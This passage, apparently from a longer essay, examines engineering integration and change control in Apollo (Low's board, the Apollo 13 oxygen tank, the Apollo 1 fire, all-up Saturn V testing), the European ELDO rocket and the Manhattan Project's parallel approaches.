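
NASA told its boards to keep engineering changes to a minimum and approve them only to correct a hazard or meet an agreed performance requirement, although it also asked them to look favourably on large savings. The bracket qualifies as a hazard. Someone suggests putting rubber washers under the old bracket, which would add only 20 grams, but the guidance engineers object that the box would shift and lose its alignment. The board approves the thicker arm, with a notch to clear the pipe.

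The board records its decision in a written directive. The manufacturer has no contract to make the part until NASA's contracting officer uses the directive to authorise the work. MIT issues the drawing with a new revision letter, and a notice amends the interface document. The centre's records show when technicians should fit the new bracket to each lander and when they actually do, so managers can check that people have carried out the decision. If another bracket cracks a year later, investigators can look up which landers still have the old type.

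Nobody involved understands the whole lander. Each person assesses one effect of the proposal, and the chairman has to weigh the assessments. The procedure depends on the proposal reaching everyone it affects. If the vibration specialist had not received a copy, the board would have heard no objection from him and would probably have assumed he had none.

### Low's board in Houston

The rules had existed for almost three years when NASA found out how loosely people had applied them to the spacecraft. After a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, investigators could not establish exactly what their spacecraft had contained. In *The Spaceships*, a memoir of the period, Low counts the poor control of changes among NASA's mistakes. He took charge of the Apollo spacecraft in April 1967. The two craft together had 4 million parts and 100,000 drawings, and Low thought that no one could keep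 all the details in his head.

Low started from the assumption that any change was undesirable. A change invalidated the test and flight experience with the old design, and its effects could go far beyond those engineers had identified. One example was a rubbery insulator called RTV. After moisture condensed on bare electrical terminals during a Mercury flight and some equipment failed, Apollo's engineers coated all the electrical connections with RTV. It kept the moisture out very well, but they later discovered that it burned in oxygen, which filled the spacecraft's cabin.

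Low's Configuration Control Board met on Fridays at noon and often sat into the night. It included the spacecraft designer Max Faget, the heads of flight operations and of the astronauts, the managers responsible for Apollo at North American and Grumman, a doctor and a scientist. The members asked whether each change was necessary and how it would affect the rest of the machine, the computer programs, the crew and the tracking stations on the ground. They also asked what it would cost, what it would weigh and how long it would take. Low made every decision himself, usually on the spot, and explained it in front of the people who liked it least.

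Between June 1967 and July 1969 the board met 90 times and considered 1,697 changes, about 19 a meeting. It approved 1,341 (79 per cent) and rejected 356. Low explains that the board rejected few because reviewers had already screened the proposals and passed on only those they considered mandatory for flight safety. If so, the board still turned down one in five of the changes that competent engineers had considered mandatory. Low's totals do not show how many it rejected because members thought the change unnecessary and how many because they found a better remedy.

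The members gave a small piece of plastic inside an astronaut's ballpoint pen as much technical scrutiny as the command module's new hatch. Low also came to value the meetings because they put the people who built the spacecraft in one room with the people who would fly it. When he later reviewed the board's decisions, he found few, if any, that he would have made differently. But he was judging his own work after it had succeeded, and the figures leave out any useful changes that engineers did not propose because the review was so demanding.

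The difficulty of a change depended partly on how much spare weight the design allowed. Low's engineers redesigned the command module's parachutes to carry a heavier craft, which gave them a margin of 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) and made other changes to the module fairly simple and cheaper. They found no such margin in the lunar module, so they had to shave off ounces elsewhere to make room for each improvement.

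The method was expensive. At Huntsville the paperwork began to reach unmanageable proportions, and the Saturn V office spent several weeks working out which instructions took precedence over which. In Bilstein's account, Eberhard Rees, von Braun's deputy and later his successor, called the principles "extremely fruitful" given the cost of the program and the consequences of failure, but said that with less money, control at that level could have been prohibitively expensive. His warning matters to project managers who copy Apollo's boards without its budget, because he thought the boards had worked.

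### The European rocket

Europa I, the rocket that was failing while Apollo succeeded, had no board with Low's power. The European Space Vehicle Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) was responsible for the rocket. Britain built the first stage, France the second and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellite, and other members supplied ground equipment and telemetry equipment, which reports a rocket's performance by radio.

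When German and Italian engineers first connected their portions of the ELDO vehicle, the diameters of the connecting rings did not match. Agreeing on the diameter beforehand would have prevented this. The problem between the British and French stages was harder to foresee. As those stages separated, the sequence of electrical signals caused complex interactions between their electrical systems, and the flight failed. Johnson attributes all but one of ELDO's multi-stage failures to interface difficulties.

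Within a year of ELDO's official start, its staff and the governments had recognised the "interface problem", and they formed an Industrial Integrating Group to deal with it. They also adopted some American methods, though haphazardly. But none of this gave ELDO authority over the firms. In Apollo, a contractor could build a changed part only after NASA had authorised the change, and NASA was ultimately paying for the work on both sides of the interface. If a French firm and a British firm disagreed about a signal, nobody at ELDO could order either of them to change it.

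Johnson regards ELDO as "almost the exact antithesis" of American systems management, though he has a reason to draw the contrast sharply because he is arguing for the importance of systems management. His better evidence is that the Europeans then dissolved ELDO and created the European Space Agency, which borrowed a great deal from NASA and its contractors and became highly successful. Its engineers came from the same countries and many of the same industries. Because the new agency had both better methods and more authority, we cannot tell from its success how much each contributed. ELDO's record suggests that the methods achieve little when nobody can make people follow them.

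### The Apollo 13 tank

A signed drawing does not guarantee that a factory has followed it. NASA's 1970 manual required an inspection of the first finished article, but stated that this proved only that the article matched its requirements, not that it could do its job. Inspectors also missed bad workmanship. Low reports that 5 per cent of spacecraft components that were otherwise ready to install failed when NASA shook them, and 10.3 per cent failed when NASA heated and cooled them. On the second flight of the Saturn V, in April 1968, one stage had crossed wires between two of its engines. After one of them failed, the command to close its oxygen valve instead closed the valve of a healthy engine.

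The oxygen tank that exploded on Apollo 13 two years later is a more serious test of configuration control, because the fault began with a written change that went through the proper channels. The Apollo 13 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations, and Recommendations* concluded that the accident resulted from an unusual combination of mistakes and a somewhat unforgiving design, not from chance.

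Beech Aircraft made the tank for North American, which built the service module. Electric heaters inside the tank kept the oxygen at the right pressure, and two thermostatic switches would cut off the current if the heaters became too hot. North American's 1962 specification required 28 volts, the spacecraft's own supply. In 1965 North American issued a revision that required 65 volts for pressurising the tank on the ground, because the launch centre used the higher voltage to save time. Beech kept ordering switches to the old specification, rated at 30 volts, and nobody at NASA, North American or Beech noticed this in their reviews of the documents.

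The mismatch did no harm for years. The switches could carry current at 65 volts while closed, and they stayed closed because the tank was always fairly full of very cold oxygen when the heaters were on. They would fail only when opening at that voltage, and no test required them to do so. Beech had warmed them in an oven to check that they opened, but without the heater current running through them. After the 1967 fire, NASA re-examined the high-pressure oxygen system for fire hazards, but the reviewers also missed the tank's deficiencies.

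During a countdown rehearsal in March 1970, the tank released only 8 per cent of its contents when it should have released 50, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, NASA's history of the lunar missions. Engineers from the launch centre discussed the problem with colleagues in Houston, at North American and at Beech, and concluded that a loose filling tube was probably letting gas escape. The tube may have come loose at North American's plant, where, according to *Moonport*, a shelf holding the tank had dropped about 5 centimetres. The launch crew used the heaters to boil off the oxygen, which took eight hours at 65 volts.

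As the tank emptied, it warmed up, and the switches began to open for the first time with the current on. The arc between their contacts welded them shut. The heaters stayed on, and parts of the assembly probably reached about 1,000°F (540°C), which badly damaged the insulation on nearby wires. Nearly 56 hours into the flight, a short circuit in the damaged wiring set the insulation on fire inside the tank.

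The review board called the missed switches a serious oversight shared by all three organisations. This is easy to do when each can assume that another has checked. Beech knew from the 1965 change what voltage the heaters would receive, but somebody still had to check that the switches, a small part supplied by another firm, could take it. If anyone had compared the two figures, 65 and 30 volts, the fault would have been obvious. A narrow AI tool could make such comparisons continuously, provided that somebody had recorded that the switches shared a circuit with the heaters.

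Comparing documents would not have exposed the danger in the emptying procedure, because it broke no rule. The heater voltage and current stayed within their specified limits, and nobody had set a limit on how long the heaters could run with the tank nearly empty. To object, an engineer would have had to know that the switches had never opened under load and realise that this procedure would require them to. Many of the officials who reviewed the procedure before the flight did not know how long the heaters had been on. Nobody checked the ammeters on the launch centre's control panel for a steady reading after the tank had warmed up, which would have shown that the switches had not opened.

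## The people who held the whole design together

Someone who knew both how the launch crew planned to empty Apollo 13's oxygen tank and what the tank's switches could withstand might have stopped the procedure. Connecting knowledge from different parts of a project is the job of an *integrator*, a person or group responsible for the whole system rather than any one part. No integrator on Apollo could know everything, so it matters how much one needs to know.

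### How much an integrator has to know

Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system that IBM wrote for its mainframes in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* he draws on that experience to argue that the most important quality of a design is *conceptual integrity*, which means that the whole design follows one set of ideas. Someone who has learned part of it can then guess how the rest will behave. Brooks thought a design could have this quality only if it came from one mind or a few minds that agreed.

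Brooks had learned this from his own mistake. A group of ten designers offered to write the specifications for the system's control program in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. The manager of 150 programmers said his people could do it on time and would otherwise sit idle. Brooks chose the programmers. They also finished three months late, and he estimated that their muddled design added a year to the debugging.

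Brooks's designers decide what the user sees, such as the face and hands of a clock, and leave the gears to others, so they do not need to know how everything works. This is fine as long as the others can build whatever the designers ask for. Spacecraft builders often found that they couldn't, and then somebody had to know enough about how the spacecraft worked inside to change the plan.

Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt examined that kind of knowledge in *Knowledge Specialization, Organizational Coupling, and the Boundaries of the Firm* (2001). They studied how aircraft engine control systems changed from mechanical and hydraulic devices to digital electronics. The engine makers bought much of this equipment from suppliers but kept engineers who understood it. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt attribute this to the uneven pace at which the technologies developed and the unpredictable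 effects of a change in one part on others. An engine maker that understood only the parts it made could not specify a new kind of controller, or notice that the controller had upset an assumption elsewhere in the engine. Their evidence comes from a handful of large firms in one industry, and it cannot show how a firm without such engineers would have fared.

The two accounts fit different stages of a project. A few people could keep the scheme of lunar-orbit rendezvous in their heads, and that scheme gave Apollo much of the unity that Brooks wanted. After NASA adopted it, the integrators' daily work was closer to what Brusoni and his colleagues describe.

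### Mueller's offices and NASA's own engineers

When George Mueller arrived in 1963, the heads of the space flight centres took orders about projects from one set of officials in Washington and general direction from another. On 1 November NASA put the Huntsville, Houston and Florida centres under Mueller. He divided the Apollo office at headquarters into five parts: program control (budgets and schedules), systems engineering, testing, flight operations, and reliability and quality. The Apollo office at each centre then adopted the same five divisions. An engineer responsible for testing in Huntsville had a counterpart in Houston, Florida and Washington, and could telephone any of them without going through von Braun and another centre's director. People called the pattern "GEM boxes", after Mueller's initials.

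Headquarters also needed technical advice from outside the centres it supervised. In 1962, at NASA's request, AT&T set up a subsidiary called Bellcomm, whose engineers built no hardware and analysed the mission as a whole, including where to land. NASA also hired General Electric to work on reliability, checkout equipment and the integration of the spacecraft with the rocket. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, nobody at the centres complained about the reliability and checkout work, because they wanted the help. Integration was more delicate, because a contractor would be studying how the centres' own products fitted together.

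In late 1963 Joseph Shea, by then the spacecraft manager in Houston, asked Max Faget to choose engineers from his laboratories as subsystem managers. Each followed one subsystem from design through manufacture and testing, and was responsible for its cost, schedule and reliability. Before changing anything, a manager had to resolve any conflict with the other subsystems. *Chariots for Apollo* calls this an excellent way of restraining engineers who were always looking for chances to improve good hardware.

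NASA's laboratories could also test a contractor's product and prove it unsuitable. North American had chosen the Marquardt company to make the small thrusters that turned the spacecraft, for both the command module and the service module. *Chariots for Apollo* describes tests at NASA's Lewis laboratory in Ohio, which showed that the thrusters would burn up in the heat of re-entry. Houston told North American to keep them on the service module, which the crew would discard before re-entry, and to find a different type for the command module. Lewis did not make thrusters for Apollo, but its engineers knew enough about them to see that Marquardt's would suit only the service module.

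Physical models exposed other problems. In April 1964 a hundred people gathered at North American's plant in Downey, California, to inspect a full-scale mock-up of the first version of the command module. They wrote 110 requests for changes, of which the review board approved 70, rejected 26 and kept 14 for study. The board's main concern was that three astronauts lying side by side in pressurised suits could hardly move.

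The contractors did some of the integrating themselves. Grumman's managers complained to Shea that the mission plan changed so often that their engineers could not decide what components the lunar module needed. With North American and MIT, they picked an arbitrary launch date, 6 May 1968, and worked out every step from the moment the rocket rolled towards the launch pad until a ship recovered the capsule. The plan took four months to write and filled three thick volumes. Any team could look up what its equipment had to do at a given minute of the flight. Brooks wanted a few people who agreed with each other to hold the design in their heads, but on Apollo several thousand people could rely partly on this document instead.

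### Oppenheimer and Groves

Two men with very different knowledge shared the integrator's job in the Manhattan Project. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, remembered that Oppenheimer understood everything in the laboratory, from the chemistry to the machine shop, and could keep it all in his head. Bethe was a friend and was probably being generous, but the laboratory was small compared with the plants, and a very quick physicist could follow most of its work.

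Oppenheimer had no authority over those plants. Groves was in charge of them, along with the contractors, the supply of scarce materials and the preparations for using the bomb. He was an engineer, not a physicist, and relied on two scientists, James Conant and Richard Tolman, for technical advice. He knew what each site had to deliver and when, but he could not have checked Oppenheimer's calculations.

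For some time neither man saw how a process they had set aside could help the others. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, had found a way to enrich uranium slightly by passing it through tall heated pipes. The method was hopeless as a way to make bomb material on its own. In the spring of 1944 Oppenheimer realised that it could instead supply the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, which would produce more if it started with slightly richer uranium. Raising the share of uranium-235 in the feed from 0.71 to 0.89 per cent gives the same machines about a quarter more uranium-235 to collect.

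Groves ordered a plant in June 1944 and gave the builders ninety days. Only he had the authority to order it, but Oppenheimer had seen from the physics how the process connected to the rest of the project. Ten years later Groves testified that Oppenheimer had called the delay a terrible scientific blunder, and that he agreed, because they had failed to consider the process as a portion of the whole.

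### Flying every stage at once

Von Braun's engineers had learned to test a rocket in steps. They flew the first stage of the Saturn I with ballast on top and added a working second stage only after the first had worked in flight. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, a collection of memoirs, von Braun recalls that the Saturn V would have needed at least ten uncrewed flights under this approach. He thought the first landing would perhaps have come on the seventeenth flight.

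Mueller rejected the approach within two months of arriving. According to the Los Angeles Times (2015), he was a radar researcher with a doctorate in physics who had worked on the Titan missile at the company that became TRW. Its engineers had also advised the Air Force on Minuteman, the first missile to fly with all its stages live from the start. In his memorandum *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (1963), dated 31 October, Mueller told the three centre directors that the first Saturn V should fly with every stage live and carry a complete spacecraft, which should re-enter the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the Moon. He wanted mission planners to assume that a crew could fly after two successful flights, although the official schedule kept the first crew for the seventh rocket.

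Von Braun, who remembered the conversation as being in 1964, thought the idea sounded reckless. Mueller questioned what a partial test could prove. Engineers would fill the dummy upper stages with water, which is about fourteen times as dense as the liquid hydrogen in the real ones. The dummies would therefore be much shorter, so the rocket would have a different shape and bend differently in flight. Engineers could get the right shape by filling full-sized tanks with liquid hydrogen, but then they might as well burn it.

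Suppose, for illustration, that each of three stages works nine times in ten, and engineers repeat each kind of flight until it succeeds. Testing in steps takes on average 1/0.9 flights with one live stage, 1/0.9² with two and 1/0.9³ with all three, or about 3.7 flights in total. Testing everything at once takes about 1.4. It needs fewer flights at any level of reliability, because testing in steps ends with the same complete flight. The case for steps therefore has to rest on factors this calculation omits. A failure destroys less hardware if most of the rocket is ballast, and engineers can trace the cause more easily if they have changed only one thing.

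NASA reduced these risks with more ground testing. Engineers fired each stage on a test stand, and Huntsville built a simulator that ran the main systems of all three stages together. Mueller recalled in Air & Space's *A&S Interview* that von Braun's people still tried to persuade Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, that the plan was foolish. Seamans listened and told them to talk to Mueller.

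The first Saturn V flew on 9 November 1967, ten months later than Mueller had scheduled. The flight, called Apollo 4, succeeded. Engineers had planned 4,098 measurements during it, according to American Spacecraft's *Apollo 4*. On the second flight, in April 1968, the rocket shook violently along its length, two second-stage engines shut down and the third-stage engine would not restart. As NASA recounts, von Braun argued that a crew would probably have survived but admitted that nobody could go to the Moon with three engines out. Engineers traced the faults. The third Saturn V took three astronauts around the Moon that December, and Armstrong's crew flew on the sixth.

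Von Braun later wrote that the landing could not have happened as early as 1969 without Mueller's decision. The outcome doesn't prove that the risk was as small as Mueller believed. If the first stage had failed early in the 1967 flight, NASA would have lost a whole Saturn V and learned nothing about its upper stages. But Mueller had asked whether the test resembled what NASA meant to fly, as a good integrator would. Huntsville's engineers had not asked this, although they knew far more about rocket stages than he did.

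### The Apollo 1 fire

On the afternoon of 27 January 1967, the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into a command module on top of an unfuelled Saturn rocket to rehearse a countdown. Technicians closed the hatches and filled the cabin with pure oxygen. The radio and telephone links kept failing, so controllers paused the countdown with ten minutes left. At 6:31 p.m. one of the crew reported a fire. About fifteen seconds later the pressure burst the cabin. All three men died from breathing toxic gas.

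The Apollo 204 Review Board investigated the fire on mission 204, which NASA later named Apollo 1. The board never identified the source with certainty, but thought the most likely one was an electrical arc near the cabin floor. Several earlier decisions had made a spark deadly, and NASA had a reason for most of them.

Pure oxygen saved weight, because a cabin with two gases would have needed nitrogen tanks, extra plumbing and an instrument to keep measuring the mixture. Discover's *Why Apollo Had a Flammable Pure Oxygen Environment* adds a safety argument, that if the instrument failed, the crew might lose consciousness before realising anything was wrong. NASA also reasoned that the cabin would hold only five pounds per square inch in space, so a trained crew could handle any fire, and four Mercury crews had already flown in pure oxygen. According to Popular Science's *Why Did NASA Still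 Use Pure Oxygen After the Apollo 1 Fire?*, Robert Gilruth made the change to one gas official in August 1962.

But on the launch pad, technicians kept the cabin at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the pressure of the outside air, rather than at five. It therefore held more than three times as much oxygen as it would in space, and more than five times as much as the same volume of ordinary air, so the argument about trained crews and small fires did not apply there.

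The cabin also contained a great deal that could burn. *Moonport* recounts that Emmanuel Roth, a medical researcher, had warned NASA in 1964 that most fabrics would burn violently in pure oxygen. The board found flammable material close to possible sources of ignition, and found that North American's and Houston's specifications differed on how much to allow and where to put it. The wiring had faults in its design and installation. The coolant was corrosive and combustible, and its pipes had a long history of leaks, although the investigators had no evidence that it started the fire.

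NASA had told North American not to fit the hatch with explosive bolts like Mercury's, because astronauts would be working in the cabin without pressure suits and an accidental opening would have killed them. The inner hatch opened inwards, and cabin pressure held it shut. It measured roughly a thousand square inches, so every extra pound per square inch pressed on it with a force of about 450 kilograms. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* explains that the crew needed at least ninety seconds to open the hatches even in normal conditions. Once the fire began heating the gas, nobody inside could have moved the inner one.

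Each decision looked tolerable if the others caused no trouble. A cautious engineer could accept the slow hatch if nothing in the cabin was likely to burn, and the pure oxygen if the crew could get out quickly. The board recommended a hatch that would open in two or three seconds. Such a hatch might have saved the crew even in pure oxygen.

The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences reported in its *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968) that NASA's only explanation was that its officials knew a fire needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and believed they had removed every source of ignition. That left them depending on a single safeguard in a cabin full of wiring. The committee thought years of success with pure oxygen had made people complacent. This spacecraft had spent more than six hours in pure oxygen above atmospheric pressure during earlier tests without a fire.

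NASA's rules encouraged the same mistake. According to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, safety officials routinely classed a test as hazardous only if it involved hazards such as a fuelled rocket, high-pressure tanks or live explosives. The countdown rehearsal involved none of these, so no fire, rescue or medical teams stood by. The astronauts had asked to practise an emergency escape at the end of this test because a later one, with a fuelled rocket, counted as dangerous. Frank Borman, the astronaut on the review board, said afterwards that none of them had seriously considered a fire in the spacecraft.

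### Integrating and approving

The officials who had organised Apollo so that somebody would look at the whole had reviewed this spacecraft several times. North American and NASA reviewed its preliminary design from November 1964 and its detailed design in early 1966. NASA inspected the finished craft that summer and issued a Certificate of Flight Worthiness. In October a board of centre directors, chaired by Mueller, the head of human spaceflight, certified the design subject to a list of unfinished items. Samuel Phillips, the program director, held another review in December and closed most of the items.

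Phillips had already found serious trouble at North American. Late in 1965 he took a team there to learn why the spacecraft and the second stage of the Saturn V were late and over budget. In his notes to the company's president, now known as the *Phillips Report* (1965), he wrote that its program managers did not define or control the interfaces between the departments working for them. Each manager directly controlled less than half of the labour on his own program. The company's engineers did too little systems engineering and did not follow the agreed procedures for controlling changes. Government inspectors kept finding defects that the company's inspectors had missed. Phillips also objected that North American was shipping hardware that still needed thousands of hours of work.

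Eight months later, NASA accepted the command module in which the crew would die, with 113 significant engineering orders still outstanding. Engineers issued 623 more after delivery, and 22 of the most recent were still missing from the configuration records on the day of the fire. Phillips had diagnosed the problem correctly, but it continued, partly because NASA's own managers kept accepting unfinished work.

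The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo summarising his report, notes that the report had little direct bearing on the fire. Phillips was mainly concerned with schedules, costs and workmanship. A better-run contractor would probably have installed better wiring, but NASA had chosen the oxygen, and Phillips did not question that choice in his main findings.

Reviewers approve a part when it meets its requirements or when somebody has dealt with the items on a list. Integrators also have to ask how the parts will behave together in conditions that no requirement covers. The two jobs are easy to confuse because they can involve the same people, meeting and signature, and people reviewing the output of AI tools could easily confuse them too. At the October board, a director could have confirmed that the hatch sealed, that the oxygen system held its pressure and that the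 pad test followed an accepted procedure. To discover the danger, he would have had to ask what would happen if something burned in that cabin on the ground.

Nobody in either program understood every part, and the fire doesn't show that anybody needed to. An integrator had to know enough to ask the specialists awkward questions and recognise a poor answer. He also needed help from people who did not work for the contractor, such as the Lewis engineers who tested the thrusters. NASA had plenty of such expertise and independent help in 1967. Roth, for example, was an adviser who had given his warning at NASA's request.

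NASA could also have answered the question by experiment. After the accident, engineers set fire to a full-scale mock-up of the cabin in similar conditions, and the fire closely followed the course of the real one. The board recommended such tests for the redesigned craft. George Low, the new spacecraft manager, also faced more people whose job was to ask for reasons. American Spacecraft's *Race with the Decade* describes how a group reviewing materials in Houston demanded that he defend a decision about one of the cables. Low reminded its spokesman that the group could only recommend, but he then required his own change board to assess all such exceptions and send them to Phillips in Washington.

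The mock-up tests led NASA to a compromise on the cabin gas. Crews still flew in pure oxygen at five pounds per square inch, but technicians filled the cabin with 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen while it was on the pad. The astronauts breathed pure oxygen inside their suits so that nitrogen would not bubble out of their blood as the cabin pressure fell during the climb. To agree on the mixture, specialists in fire, cabin structure and the human body had to work together.

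## Searching without a blueprint: the Manhattan Project

Apollo's integrators knew, at least in outline, what the parts were, so they could ask whether the parts would work together. Groves and Oppenheimer often did not know what the parts were. They had to build factories for materials that nobody had properly measured, to supply a weapon not yet designed. The signed documents and change boards that NASA relied on twenty years later would have been of little use to them.

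### The factor of ten

Groves had been in charge for less than three weeks when he first visited the University of Chicago's laboratory, on 5 October 1942. Arthur Compton, its director, gathered about fifteen senior scientists, including Fermi, to explain how much uranium-235 or plutonium a bomb would need. In *Groves on Making the Bomb*, an extract from his memoir, Groves recalls asking how accurate their estimate was. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they calmly told him it was correct within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who must be ready to serve anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

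The amount of material needed for a bomb determined the size of the plants. Suppose Groves had ordered a plant that, on the scientists' best estimate, would make enough for one bomb a month. If a bomb needed a tenth as much material, the plant would make enough for one every three days, but if it needed ten times as much, each bomb would take ten months.

Nobody could have written an interface control document between such a plant and Los Alamos. It would have had to specify how much material the plant would deliver, how pure it would be and when it would arrive. But Los Alamos could not say how pure the plutonium had to be until it had settled on a bomb design, and it could not be sure of a design until it had measured plutonium like the plant's. The plant's engineers could not provide any until they had built a reactor. In 1942 each side needed an answer from the other, whereas Apollo's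 panels argued over figures that the engineers on each side could calculate or test.

People later asked Groves how he could have known enough to make decisions. In *General Leslie Groves's Interview* (Voices of the Manhattan Project), he replies that "nobody knew any better".

The scientists at least knew about the factor-of-ten gap. The more serious worry was unforeseeable uncertainty, the chance that the materials or machines had some property nobody had thought of. Both kinds of ignorance kept Groves from planning in the ordinary way, and he dealt with both by funding more than one approach.

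### Betting on several horses

*Parallel approaches* means pursuing several solutions to one problem at once because nobody can yet tell which will work. The alternative is to commit to the most promising solution and try another only if it fails. Suppose each method has an even chance of working in time, and the failure of one doesn't make the others more likely to fail. One method gives a 50 per cent chance of success, two give 75, three about 88 and four about 94. Each extra method adds half as much as the one before. According to Lenfle, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force, likewise saw little benefit in pursuing more than three or four.

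James Conant, who was advising on the bomb before Groves arrived, made the case for this policy in a letter to Vannevar Bush in May 1942. The rival methods looked equally promising, he wrote, but some would probably reach production six months or a year later than others. Anyone who dropped a few of them at that stage "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Later that month the scientific committee recommended pushing four methods towards full production:

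- Gaseous diffusion forces a uranium gas through a barrier full of tiny holes, which the lighter atoms pass through slightly faster.
- The centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier atoms collect towards the outside.
- The electromagnetic method sends charged atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the paths of the lighter ones more.
- A nuclear reactor makes plutonium.

By the autumn the committee was tempted to back only Lawrence's electromagnetic method, but Conant talked it out of this. Gosling describes how the experts' rankings then changed within weeks. On 12 November the Military Policy Committee, to which Groves reported, cancelled the centrifuge because the model shook so badly that its parts kept breaking. Two days later the scientists ranked gaseous diffusion below both the reactor and the electromagnetic plant. Groves then sent Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, and three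 DuPont representatives around the laboratories for a final review. Lewis's group ranked gaseous diffusion first, although in November its developers had not yet separated any uranium-235. The group wanted only a small electromagnetic plant, because it doubted that Lawrence's method could ever make enough uranium-235 for a weapon.

Groves hired DuPont even though the company had told him that, at best, it could mass-produce plutonium by 1945, and that it thought the chances were low. In December the committees compromised on the size of the electromagnetic plant, and President Roosevelt approved all three routes.

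### Building plants before the research was done

Groves also refused to let one stage of work wait for another. He wrote that he had decided almost at once to abandon "all normal orderly procedures" in developing the plants. Lenfle points out that engineers, including Groves, had overlapped design and construction before, but nobody had extended the practice to basic science.

When Groves visited Chicago in October 1942, he was ready to force a decision on the reactor's design, although Fermi would not demonstrate a self-sustaining chain reaction until December. Compton had been holding back, partly because he was unsure that a helium-cooled reactor was the best choice. His engineers also could not finish their studies without an exact value for *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, the chain reaction dies out.

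DuPont's engineers then designed the Hanford plant, its novel components and a pilot plant at Oak Ridge all at once, while physicists were still doing the underlying research. Ordinarily the pilot plant would have come first, but Henry Smyth's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, explains that there was not enough time or information to make the Oak Ridge reactor an early version of the Hanford ones. DuPont therefore had to design, build and run Hanford without much guidance from Oak Ridge. The reactor there was more useful as the source of the first plutonium that resembled what Hanford would make.

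Gosling says that Groves's managers froze designs for three unproven processes knowing that later findings would force changes. This led to shutdowns and prolonged troubleshooting once the plants began trial runs. Apollo's managers tried to avoid changing an approved design, but Groves's managers accepted changes because starting a plant early and rebuilding it could still be faster than waiting to start.

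### Two bombs, and a backup that nobody expected to need

Los Alamos also pursued more than one design. In the *gun* design, an explosive fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, and together they are enough for an explosive chain reaction. In the *implosion* design, explosives surround a piece of material and squeeze it from all sides until it can sustain the same reaction. A small third group studied a fusion bomb, which Oppenheimer did not expect to be ready during the war.

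Gunnery was old and well understood, so the gun had priority. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, because plutonium was the less familiar material and a gun that worked with it would also work with uranium after minor changes. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist, experimented with implosion in relative obscurity and struggled to get the material to collapse evenly.

The mathematician John von Neumann visited Los Alamos late in 1943. According to the Department of Energy, he suggested that a much faster implosion would be more even, need less material and make extremely pure plutonium unnecessary. Until then, any plutonium bomb had seemed to require that purity, but his proposal implied that only the gun design did. Oppenheimer gave the job of perfecting implosion to George Kistiakowsky.

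Lenfle quotes the engineering scholar D. L. Marples, who argued that designers need to attempt at least two radically different solutions before they can see what their problem really is. For example, a team working only on the gun would have had no reason to ask whether it needed pure plutonium.

### The summer of 1944

The gun had to bring its two pieces together before the chain reaction began. A stray neutron could start the reaction too early, and the pieces would then melt or blow apart with little force. Plutonium supplies some stray neutrons itself, because a few of its nuclei split without being struck, a process called *spontaneous fission*. Physicists knew about it, but had been able to measure it only in tiny samples made with a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles.

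In April 1944 Los Alamos received the first plutonium from the Oak Ridge reactor. It fissioned spontaneously at five times the rate of the samples made in cyclotrons. The cause was plutonium-240, a heavier form that is produced when plutonium left in a reactor absorbs another neutron. Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who had discovered plutonium, had warned that this was likely.

The physicists kept measuring until July and got the same result. On 17 July the project's leaders gave up the plutonium gun. In Lenfle's summary, they now had plutonium but no bomb design that could use it, and a gun design that would work with uranium but not enough uranium for it.

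Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory within two weeks. Robert Bacher headed a division that would experiment with implosion and design the bomb around it, and Kistiakowsky another for the explosives. Hans Bethe kept the theoretical division. Captain William Parsons of the Navy, who had given implosion a low priority, became responsible for building the complete weapon and getting it to its target.

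Oppenheimer could move so quickly because the gun's remaining problems were mostly engineering, which freed many of its people, and because Kistiakowsky's group already knew what the new staff needed to learn. He also took precautions in case the measurements were wrong. On 18 July he told Groves that the laboratory would stop work on the plutonium gun immediately, but in a way that would let it resume at any point in the next month with a delay of no more than a month. He did not want to lose any essential people or equipment in that time.

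Moving people to a new problem is different from adding more of them, because it relies on their ability to learn new work. A physicist who had spent a year on the gun could learn to work on implosion, even though, as Lenfle notes, the change took the laboratory from nuclear physics into the physics of fluids. A narrow AI tool built for gun calculations could not have switched to implosion, so somebody would have had to find or build another.

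Groves gave General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a revised timetable on 7 August. He was confident of one uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, and of one or two more by the end of that year. Implosion bombs might be ready in the second quarter of 1945 if the experiments went well. If the project had abandoned implosion in 1943, it could therefore still have built the Hiroshima bomb, but the plutonium from Hanford would have been useless, and the United States would have had two or three bombs at most in 1945.

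### Rival plants in series

The uranium plants were also failing to deliver. The electromagnetic plant, Y-12, kept breaking down, and the builders of the gaseous diffusion plant, K-25, still had trouble with the barrier. Groves decided to build a thermal diffusion plant, S-50, to supply Y-12 with slightly richer uranium. That decision had wider consequences because K-25 could be used in the same way.

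A production committee worked out how to connect the plants, keeping several arrangements open because nobody yet knew exactly how K-25 would perform. At first both S-50 and K-25 fed Y-12 directly. In February 1945 the committee expected the best order to be S-50, then K-25, then Y-12, and K-25's results confirmed this in April.

This order made K-25 useful before it was finished. In December 1942 Conant had considered it a disadvantage of gaseous diffusion that the plant would produce no enriched uranium until all of it was running. According to the Y-12 site's own history, K-25's first stage started in January 1945 and its product was reaching Y-12 by March, although its last stage did not start until August. Los Alamos could not have used the product of a half-finished K-25 directly, but Y-12 could enrich it further.

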